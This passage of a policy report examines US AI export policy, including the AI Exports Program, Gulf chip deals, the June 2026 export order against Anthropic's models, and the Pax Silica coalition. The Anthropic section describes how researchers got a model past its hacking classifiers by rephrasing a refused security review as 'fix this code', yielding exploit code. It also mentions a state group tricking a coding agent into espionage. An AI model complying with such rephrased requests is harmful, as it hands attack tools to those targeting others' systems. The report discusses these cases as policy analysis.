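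President Trump adopted a version of this on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* dates the launch to 21 October. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes delays and some confusion before the department announced a call for proposals in March 2026.

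Companies had from 1 April to 30 June to form consortia and apply. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required each consortium to offer a "full-stack" package with five layers:

1. hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services;
2. data pipelines and labelling;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
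5. applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or defence.

A customer does not have to buy all five parts of a package. An American company must lead each consortium, and companies from countries of concern, such as China, cannot be members. American owners must normally hold at least 51% of the company that owns a model. An American company may also supply another developer's open-weight model if that developer is not from a country of concern. A package could therefore include a French open-weight model but not Alibaba's Qwen.

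At least 51% of the hardware, by value, is supposed to be made in the United States. Exporters may struggle to reach that figure because Taiwan makes the processors and South Korea makes most of the memory. Commerce can approve a package that falls short. In exceptional cases, it can also let a foreign "national champion" supply the hardware or the model for its own country. Allowing national champions is a concession to governments that want sovereign AI, meaning AI they can keep using without another state's permission, but the rest of the package would still tie them to American suppliers.

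In return, the US government introduces consortia to foreign buyers, prioritises the consortia's export licence applications and refers them to federal lenders, but it does not guarantee them a licence or a loan.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. Commerce approved 33 consortia on 16 November, the day BIS released the remote-access rule. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" for super intelligence. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 consortia. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) stresses that selection brings government support, not an export contract. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) describes a second route, open since 30 November, for companies that want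 help with a single deal and do not offer the full stack. It is too early to credit the programme with any sales.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, accept the logic of the programme but worry that it will approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The call for proposals partly addresses this by favouring markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But Commerce does not rank the applications, and it approves every one it considers to be in the national interest. A deal involving Microsoft, which needs little help reaching foreign governments, would be weaker evidence of success than a ministry dropping a contract it was about to sign with Huawei because of an American loan.

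### The Gulf agreements

The largest chip deals have come from direct talks between governments. Gulf states have money, cheap energy and land, and their rulers want their economies to depend less on oil. They also have close ties with China, which is why the US government hesitated to let them buy chips.

| Agreement | Quantity | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| UAE framework, May 2025 | Reportedly up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year | About a fifth for the Emirati company G42, the rest for American companies |
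| Licences, November 2025 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each | G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | No licence needed | The UAE government and approved companies |
| Qatar deal, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and 200,000 for American operators |

The UAE has gone furthest. In May 2025 it promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home. Since July 2026 its government (including the armed forces), G42, G42's subsidiary Core42, and American companies such as Amazon and xAI have been able to import AI chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS also intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

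The two Emirati AI companies must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or reapply to keep their privileges. If this requires American ownership or an American headquarters, the UAE will have to give up some control over its national champion, which was meant to give it AI of its own.

Under the same Federal Register notice, approved companies remain subject to BIS's controls on particular uses and users, and the remote-access rule has since become one of those controls. G42 can import 100,000 chips without seeking permission, but it needs a licence before renting a Chinese company more than the equivalent of 758 H100s. For the Gulf, Washington has largely shifted its checks from chip imports to the choice of customers.

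The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) mentions "rigorous" conditions on physical access, remote access and customer vetting, similar to those in earlier Gulf deals. BIS is to monitor compliance. The announcement does not spell out the conditions, so outsiders cannot judge how rigorous they are.

It is instructive to see what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Qatar. Suppose that all the chips were Nvidia B200s, with a TPP of about 36,000:

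**QAI: 100,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 227,000 H100s**

**American operators: 200,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 455,000 H100s**

Biden's rule might have permitted a deal of about this size. QAI's share is four and a half times Qatar's basic quota, but it is within the 320,000 H100-equivalents that a vetted company could have bought. The American operators could have put up to 7% of their compute in Qatar, so to host their share they would have needed about 6.5 million H100-equivalents worldwide between them. The biggest cloud companies could plausibly have that many by 2028.

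The difference lies more in the terms. Any qualifying company could have applied under the Diffusion Rule's published conditions, while Qatar negotiated its own. The rule also set its quotas in total processing performance (TPP), whereas the Qatar deal counts chips, so the same 300,000 chips will give Qatar much more compute if it waits for a faster generation. The amount of compute Qatar is allowed therefore rises as chips improve, as it would under the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected for rivals.

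Chip deliveries are harder to trace than export approvals. Microsoft gave one of the few public figures in November 2025, when it reported having the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden years. Measured by TPP, that equals about 6,800 H100s. Microsoft also had newer licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. G42 and OpenAI planned to open the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, in 2026. These projects are substantial but small compared with the 500,000 chips a year mentioned in reports from May 2025, and an authorisation for 300,000 chips does not show when Nvidia will be able to supply them.

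Nvidia has also announced plans for Israel, where its partners intend to use more than 200,000 of its chips by 2030, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

### Does selling compute buy influence?

Supporters of exports to partners, like supporters of chip sales to China, expect customers to become dependent on American technology. The dependence could go deeper if a country buys the chips and also adapts its hospitals, banks and ministries to American services, because switching later would be expensive. The country would also want the next generation of chips, giving it a continuing reason to stay on good terms with Washington. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that American standards for using and developing AI will spread with the products.

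G42 is the best example of the United States gaining influence by offering chips. The company used to work with Huawei and held shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. Under American pressure it began removing Huawei's equipment and sold its Chinese holdings, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The prospect of American chips evidently changed G42's behaviour, even though it had a real alternative. But Washington got these concessions before G42 received most of the chips. The example therefore shows that a seller has influence while the buyer is waiting, but is weaker evidence about whether that influence lasts.

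Customers who buy American chips may not use the rest of the American stack. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model that runs on chips from the American company Cerebras but is built on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. The full-stack programme would exclude this combination from its packages, but it cannot stop a customer from downloading Qwen once the hardware is running. Models are much easier to replace than data centres, which suggests that any lasting American influence comes from chips and cloud services.

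This kind of influence depends on being able to withdraw access, and each withdrawal gives buyers more reason to protect themselves. The American order that took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026 also affected friendly countries. An article in Just Security argues that India is already hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because Washington has moved away from a rules-based export regime. The Diffusion Rule was unpopular, but it had the advantage that buyers could read its terms. A deal with one president is easier to obtain, but the next president can cancel it more easily.

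For now, Huawei cannot make enough chips for China, let alone for the Gulf, so dissatisfied customers have few alternatives. American influence will probably be strongest in the next few years, and it will weaken if Chinese factories catch up. The United States therefore has a reason to sell now, before buyers have a choice, but also to ask for the security conditions while its influence is strongest.

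### Diversion, seizure and attack

Supporters of exports recognise the danger of diversion. The America First Policy Institute calls for consistent security rules to keep chips and cloud services from reaching adversaries. A few large, registered data centres are easier to inspect than hundreds of small resellers, which favours the Gulf model. But losing even a small share of a large site's chips matters. If QAI's 100,000 chips were B200s and 1% went missing, the loss would be 36 million TPP, slightly more than the total for the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

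A host government could also seize a data centre, or order its operator to serve a customer whom Washington opposes. The United States could respond by cutting off software updates and replacement hardware, but this would degrade the site only over months or years. An American operator can encrypt the model weights stored there and erase them remotely if it acts in time, so they may be easier to protect than the hardware.

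The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. In March, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from fire suppression, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Cloud companies spread each region over several sites so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. This precaution is designed for fires and power cuts, and it works badly when an enemy hits two sites at once.

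These sites served ordinary cloud customers, and there is no sign that the attacks delayed the training of a frontier model. A large AI campus would be a more attractive target because it holds tens of thousands of scarce chips at one fixed site, and a drone costing tens of thousands of dollars can stop it by hitting its power supply or cooling. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Iran can reach an American data centre in Abu Dhabi far more easily than one in Texas.

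The attacks did not deter Washington from loosening its controls on the UAE four months later. BIS cited the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury as one of its reasons, as Freifeld also reports. The same rule made it easier for the Emirati armed forces to buy military equipment. Access to compute has become part of what the United States offers a military partner, along with weapons and bases.

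Gulf rulers may hope that American data centres will help protect them, since the United States has more reason to defend a country where its companies have invested tens of billions of dollars. This would be deterrence by punishment, in which an attack on the data centres risks American retaliation. That risk did not stop Iran in March, when the region already had American bases and thousands of American troops. Air defences, spare capacity elsewhere and a limit on how much compute any one exposed country holds would offer more reliable protection. The Diffusion Rule's 7% ceiling would have set such a limit for each American company, although its purpose was to keep compute in trusted countries, not to protect it from attack.

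## Access to AI models: the US export order to Anthropic in June 2026

Most companies that use frontier AI send requests over the internet to a model running on someone else's computers. For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government treated this use as an export that needed a licence. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had dropped as too burdensome, would not have required one.

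### The shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests related to hacking, including many that are probably harmless.

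Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way past these safeguards. According to Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, they took open-source code with known flaws, added some new ones, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. When Fable 5 refused, they asked it to "fix this code" instead. It did, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

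The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, by then the former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company refused. Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States, with no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, which it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

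On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). When the order ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations and was still working with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones.

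### How an export law reached a running model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law behind US controls on dual-use goods, software and technology. BIS normally adds a control by publishing a rule, but it can also privately send a company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

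The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. Showing the technology to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore counted as an export to Canada.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither settles what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers three possibilities.

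| What the government might be controlling | Whom the control would reach | Legal strength |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, because customers never receive the weights | Strongest |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who obtain such answers | Arguable, if the answer is information needed to use a controlled cyber tool |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Weakest, because export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

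The letter seems to have relied on the third. This went against BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, which also covered software used remotely if no technology or source code was transferred. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that its members thought BIS lacked power over remote access. Mayer Brown adds that export law defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter did not identify the item. The worldwide scope was also hard to reconcile with the military-intelligence ground, since a risk concerning China and Russia does not obviously justify a licence requirement for Japanese banks.

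Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the government's authority plausible. If nobody can reliably separate dangerous answers from safe ones, a ban on all foreign use might be a reasonable precaution. The legal argument therefore depends partly on how well Fable's safeguards worked, which was disputed. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew it before any court had ruled, so the government could issue a similar order again. In its November rule on rented chips, BIS took a safer approach by attaching its conditions to the hardware.

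### The security reason and the economic effects

The government said it was concerned that foreign intelligence services could use the models to break into American networks. In November 2025, Anthropic had already disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into running an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A preview of Mythos later found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If a government learned of a way around the safeguards on such a model, it would have good reason to act quickly.

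The evidence that Amazon's technique was dangerous is weak, however. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the order denied Chinese spies nothing they could not get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading.

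Nationality is also a poor test of who will misuse a model. The order covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. The Chinese group had worked through ordinary commercial accounts, and a spy can get around a nationality rule fairly easily by posing as an American customer. By shutting down the models completely, Anthropic did more to stop such people than the order required, but it also took the models away from defenders. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert whom Anthropic asked to assess the research, concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity".

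None of the order's stated grounds concerned trade, and it hurt an American exporter, but it also had economic effects in allied countries. Companies using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, usually with no contractual remedy, because a government had caused the interruption rather than a fault by the supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that stopped in the middle of tasks. The direct losses were probably small, although nobody has published an estimate. The models had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's other models kept working.

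The damage to American promises of reliable supply may be greater. The order was in effect during the last eighteen days in which companies could apply to the American AI Exports Program. One part of the Commerce Department was recruiting companies to sell the full American AI stack abroad while another was showing foreign buyers how quickly they could lose access to part of it.

### Allied reactions

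The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, starting three days after the letter. President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but described the American reaction as "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to the English wording in the Grenada Chronicle. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said he would challenge anyone to "find a more trusted partner than Europe". The order treated Europeans the same as everyone else, although the Commission was then preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led coalition for AI supply chains.

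French politicians on both the far right and the far left drew the same lesson about dependence on American AI. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French AI company Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A former American official told The New York Times that it was "absurd" to allow advanced chips to go to China while preventing Canadians from using a leading model inside the United States.

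The leaders' most immediate request was for more American AI, despite all the talk of sovereignty. They discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced US models to improve their cyber defences. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron argued wider access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment.

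### The Galileo precedent and the reply

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when one state controls something everyone depends on, even its allies will duplicate it, because they can never fully believe its assurances. They think the problem is worse for AI because the models belong to private companies, which also have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

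Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, replies that the order was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, including Americans. It then turned to export controls because it had no other legal tool it could use as quickly. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no agency can recall an AI model as the Food and Drug Administration would a drug. On this reading, the order treated foreigners differently because export controls do, not because the administration wanted to keep the models for Americans.

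This account is convincing for 12 June, when Americans lost access too. It fits 26 June less well, because the government then let American organisations use Mythos 5 again while allied ones had to wait. It also does not address the argument from Galileo, which concerns what Washington can do rather than what it intended, since Europeans could want their own satellites without believing that the Pentagon had designed GPS against them.

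A stronger objection is that AI is much harder to duplicate than satellite navigation. A satellite constellation provides much the same service for years once it is in orbit, and Galileo still did not begin operating until 2016. A frontier model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves cite estimates that the cost of training one has grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, and they accept that only a handful of states can keep up. Dependent states can prepare cheaper fallbacks, such as running open-weight models on their own machines, but these would not match frontier models for cyber defence.

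British and American government testers measured that gap in July, using Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Kimi K3 got through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same task. In another test, with 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. An ally that lost access to American models would therefore have noticeably weaker tools, although it could still do much routine work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code.

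Allies may also end up using Chinese models rather than their own. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries worried about losing access may turn to Chinese AI. An open-weight model is safer in one way, because Beijing cannot switch off a copy that a customer has already downloaded. But Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing new models, so buyers who want the latest ones would depend on its permission instead of Washington's.

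There is little evidence that the order caused anyone to switch suppliers. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported a week after the letter that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies. Intelligence agencies rarely choose suppliers that quickly, so these arrangements probably reflect earlier concerns. The order may matter more as an argument in later budget debates, much as the possibility of losing GPS helped justify spending on Galileo.

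### Government review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order meant to make such emergencies less likely. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, told agencies to design a voluntary system for developers to show the government powerful new models before release. The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. Alston & Bird point out that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or approval before release.

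Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months, so a 30-day wait could use up as much as a third of the American lead in available models. The loss would usually be smaller, because developers test their models before release anyway. The benefit is that the government could learn about a dangerous capability before millions of people were using it.

The Fable case shows the limits of a voluntary review. American and British government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Commerce still stopped the model three days after the launch. Developers therefore have reason to treat later government requests as more than optional. On 26 June, at the government's request, another company, which Rostoum identifies as OpenAI, released its newest models only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Tech Policy Press calls the result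 a "de-facto licensing regime", in which US officials use export controls to decide whether a model reaches the public, only approved users or nobody.

Officials finished the review framework in August but did not publish it, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported in September. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters to allies such as Britain. If developers could no longer give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, the British government would have to rely on American judgement about models that its own banks and ministries will use.

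Publishing the criteria would help foreign buyers as well as developers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and place models with those features in an existing temporary category of controlled items. An allied company could then at least see which models carried a risk of interruption. But published thresholds would also help a hostile intelligence service identify which models were worth trying to obtain.

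### Distillation

A foreign laboratory can also gain from an American model through distillation, which means training its own model on the American model's answers. Distillation requires neither the American model's weights nor the chips it runs on, so the older export controls do not prevent it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that fear of Chinese access and distillation motivated the June order. The published accounts of the letter's legal grounds do not mention distillation, so it remains only a possible motive.

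Mayer Brown (2026) describes one aim of the executive order as protecting American intellectual property from "adversarial exploitation and theft". That could cover distillation, but distillation happens after a model is released, so a review before release can do little to prevent it. Developers mostly have to prevent it themselves, by looking for customers who send unusually large or systematic sets of questions and closing their accounts. These safeguards seem to have some effect, since they reportedly contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

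Distillers can spread their questions over many accounts or buy access through resellers, so developers who want to stop them need to know who their customers are. Better identity checks would also let a developer cut off only foreign customers under a future export order, which would give American customers much less reason to object. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

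## Pax Silica: a coalition for the AI supply chain

On 23 June 2026, while the order against Anthropic was still in force, the European Union joined Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"), a US-led coalition that aims to secure the AI supply chain from ore to finished models. The US State Department coordinates it under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. Members hope to rely less on China, especially for minerals, but the June order had just reminded many of them how much they rely on the United States.

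### The declaration of December 2025

The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Some early reports also listed the Netherlands and the UAE as signatories, but Asia Times notes that both attended without signing. Taiwan, Canada and the EU attended as guests.

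The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers every layer of the AI supply chain, including minerals, energy, chips, data centres and frontier models. The signatories "encourage" partnerships, "seek" to build trusted networks, "intend" to strengthen cooperation on investment security and "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. This wording does not oblige them to do any of these things. The declaration has no deadlines, spending targets or common list of controlled goods, and no procedure for dealing with a member that does nothing.

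Pax Silica is much looser than COCOM, the Cold War export-control body, whose members at least agreed on lists of controlled goods. No parliament has to ratify it, and a government whose companies sell heavily to China can sign without giving up those sales. This probably helped the coalition grow quickly, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of what a government will do.

Two versions of the text are in circulation. The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* calls for reducing "coercive dependencies" and for networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". A copy on the Lithuanian government's website has "excessive dependencies" instead and omits the reference to countries of concern. Governments probably signed the milder text, since the coalition's second declaration also uses the phrase "excessive dependencies".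 "Coercive" implies that a state is doing the coercing, and it would have been obvious which one, whereas "excessive" could equally describe a European ministry's reliance on American cloud services.

### From seven signatories to 26

| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
| January and February 2026 | Qatar, UAE, India |
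| March to May 2026 | Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway |
| June and July 2026 | European Union, Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal, Italy |

The table leaves out the Netherlands, which was at first a "non-signing partner". Reuters reported in June that the country would join despite a dispute with Washington over ASML.

The founders include the main producers of memory chips, photoresist and chip designs. Many later members bring minerals, money, land or a shipping route instead. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the common criticisms that the coalition is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it omits Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best available grouping of its kind.

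India's opposition criticised the government when the country was not in the first group. India joined on 20 February, during its AI summit in New Delhi, to gain access to American technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the promise of access to the full stack a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had put India in the middle tier. It also notes that Washington had not yet attached any licensing requirements.

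The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents signing as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". Critics worried that signing would reduce the EU's freedom to set its own export controls. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's bargaining position is weaker than ASML's monopoly would suggest, because Europe lacks a cohesive semiconductor policy.

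Taiwan took part in the first summit but has not signed, even though it manufactures almost all leading AI chips. The most likely reason is that almost none of the signatories has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and Beijing would object if it joined as a government. Taiwan loses no legal rights by staying out, because the declaration does not create any, and TSMC can invest in member countries without Taiwan's signature. But Taiwan has less say over the coalition's plans. The members have not promised to defend Taiwan or to share scarce chips if a blockade stops its exports.

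### How cooperation should work

US officials and the coalition's own texts describe several kinds of cooperation, which fit together roughly like this:

1. Governments map supply chains to find materials or parts that come from a single country.
2. They and private investors pay for mines, refineries and factories elsewhere.
3. They align export controls and investment screening, so that a buyer whom one member turns away cannot get the same technology from another.

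Suppose the British government blocks a Chinese company from buying a British maker of optical parts for data centres. The decision achieves little if the Chinese company can buy a similar firm in Portugal because the Portuguese government does not screen the purchase. But the declaration mentions only cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government with its own rules. The United States still relies on direct pressure for the controls it cares about most, such as those on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools.

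A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when the seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the declaration calls for protecting sensitive technologies, whose theft could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and data networks. It also proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

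These ten are the governments that had signed the first declaration by the end of February, so the others may not have been invited. Still, the group lacks Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose governments have authority over TSMC and ASML, the companies in the supply chain that are hardest to replace.

Helberg has ruled out a mechanism for collective retaliation against economic coercion, according to Prokerala's *India takes leadership role in US-led Pax Silica coalition* (2026). Pax Silica therefore relies on deterrence by denial, by developing other sources of supply, rather than deterrence by punishment. Members avoid being drawn into each other's disputes with Beijing, but until the new mines and factories open, a member under pressure has little more protection than before it joined.

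### Critical minerals

Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026) argue that China's controls on rare earths and magnets in April and October 2025 forced Washington to compromise on tariffs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the October measures "pointed a bazooka" at the industrial base of the free world.

The United States already had a Minerals Security Partnership with other countries, and NE Global reported that the partnership remained active when Pax Silica began. Pax Silica adds the users of the minerals, such as chipmakers and data centre companies, to discussions that had mostly concerned mining. In principle this could help finance mines, which can borrow more easily if they have a customer.

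Members such as Australia, Chile and the Philippines have plenty of ore, but China's advantage is mainly in refining. A refinery outside China needs buyers who will pay enough to keep it open. If an Australian plant needs twice the Chinese price to break even, a subsidy can get it built, but Chinese producers can still drive it out of business by undercutting it. The declaration mentions the related problems of overcapacity and dumping, but it contains no price floor, common tariff or promise to buy. Without such a measure, joint investment could produce refineries that close as soon as the subsidies end.

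### Money promised and projects begun

| Project | What officials announced | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million in US foreign assistance, alongside private and state investors | No public record of how much the US has spent |
| Silicon Highway, Panama | Up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo | Applications closed in August, with no confirmed award by mid-November |
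| Foundry School | Training in advanced manufacturing | Announced, with no published results |
| New Clark City, Philippines | An industrial zone of about 1,620 hectares | Site chosen, but the promised investment had not arrived by September |
| Five working groups | Joint work on policy, supply chains and security | India and partner countries named as chairs in December |

The fund is the main financial commitment. Helberg described it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance* as a way to "leverage public dollars". According to Prokerala, its investors include BlackRock, KKR, SoftBank and the state investors of Singapore (Temasek) and Abu Dhabi (Mubadala). Their contributions matter more than the public money, which is about a tenth of what Nvidia earned from licensed chip sales to China in one quarter.

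Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the US government announced in March that it intended to commit the $250 million, but could not establish whether Congress had appropriated any of the money or the State Department had spent it. A Senate committee has asked the department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, though the strategy need not list recipients or amounts.

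The Silicon Highway is meant to speed trusted shipments through customs. Shippers would attach cryptographic proof of what a container holds, and AI would compare it with manifests and customs declarations to pick out risky cargo for inspection. This could also help catch smuggled AI chips. But applicants had only eight days to bid. A company that wrongly lost its trusted status would also need a way to appeal.

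### The industrial zone at New Clark City

The coalition's largest physical project is in the Philippines. When Manila joined in April 2026, the two governments announced an "economic security zone" at New Clark City, north of the capital. The plan is to make chips and other components there so that members rely less on Chinese factories. The Philippines already assembles and tests chips, and supporters hope foreign investment will help it move into more valuable work.

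The site is near Clark Air Base, which the United States left in the early 1990s, and analysts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains* (2026) see the zone as a symbolic American return. A dispute over its legal status strengthened that comparison. On 18 May, Joshua Bingcang, head of the state agency that redevelops former bases, said Washington had asked for the zone to operate under US law and for American personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said Manila had refused both requests.

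A week later, Helberg denied seeking immunity. He said his remarks had been "taken out of context" and that he wanted legal certainty for investors. The State Department declined to explain the difference between the two accounts. Helberg was still answering questions about Philippine jurisdiction in July, when Seth (2026) interviewed him in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*. The Philippine government's position is that Philippine law applies. Investors could get much of the certainty they want from contracts that send commercial disputes to international arbitration, without exempting anyone from Philippine criminal law.

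Land is a more immediate concern for residents. Liu (2026), in *The bill for Manila's Pax Silica 'development' is far from settled*, cites an AFP report that about 1,000 Aeta, an Indigenous people, face displacement. Liu wrote in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in discrediting the project, but Philippine groups make similar objections. Farmers' organisations call the zone a "massive sellout". CEC Philippines' *Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026) calls for an assessment of the project's combined effects on mining, farmland, water and electricity across the country, because checks limited to the zone would miss most of them.

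Liu also cites an estimate that the zone would need 3 gigawatts of electricity. That is three times the planned capacity of Stargate UAE, the data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and seems high for a manufacturing site. The Philippine trade department said in August that the zone would focus on advanced manufacturing rather than AI data centres, and that foreign companies would pay for the environmental and social costs they caused. If the zone does focus on manufacturing, the estimate may be far too high, but the government would need to publish its own figures to show this.

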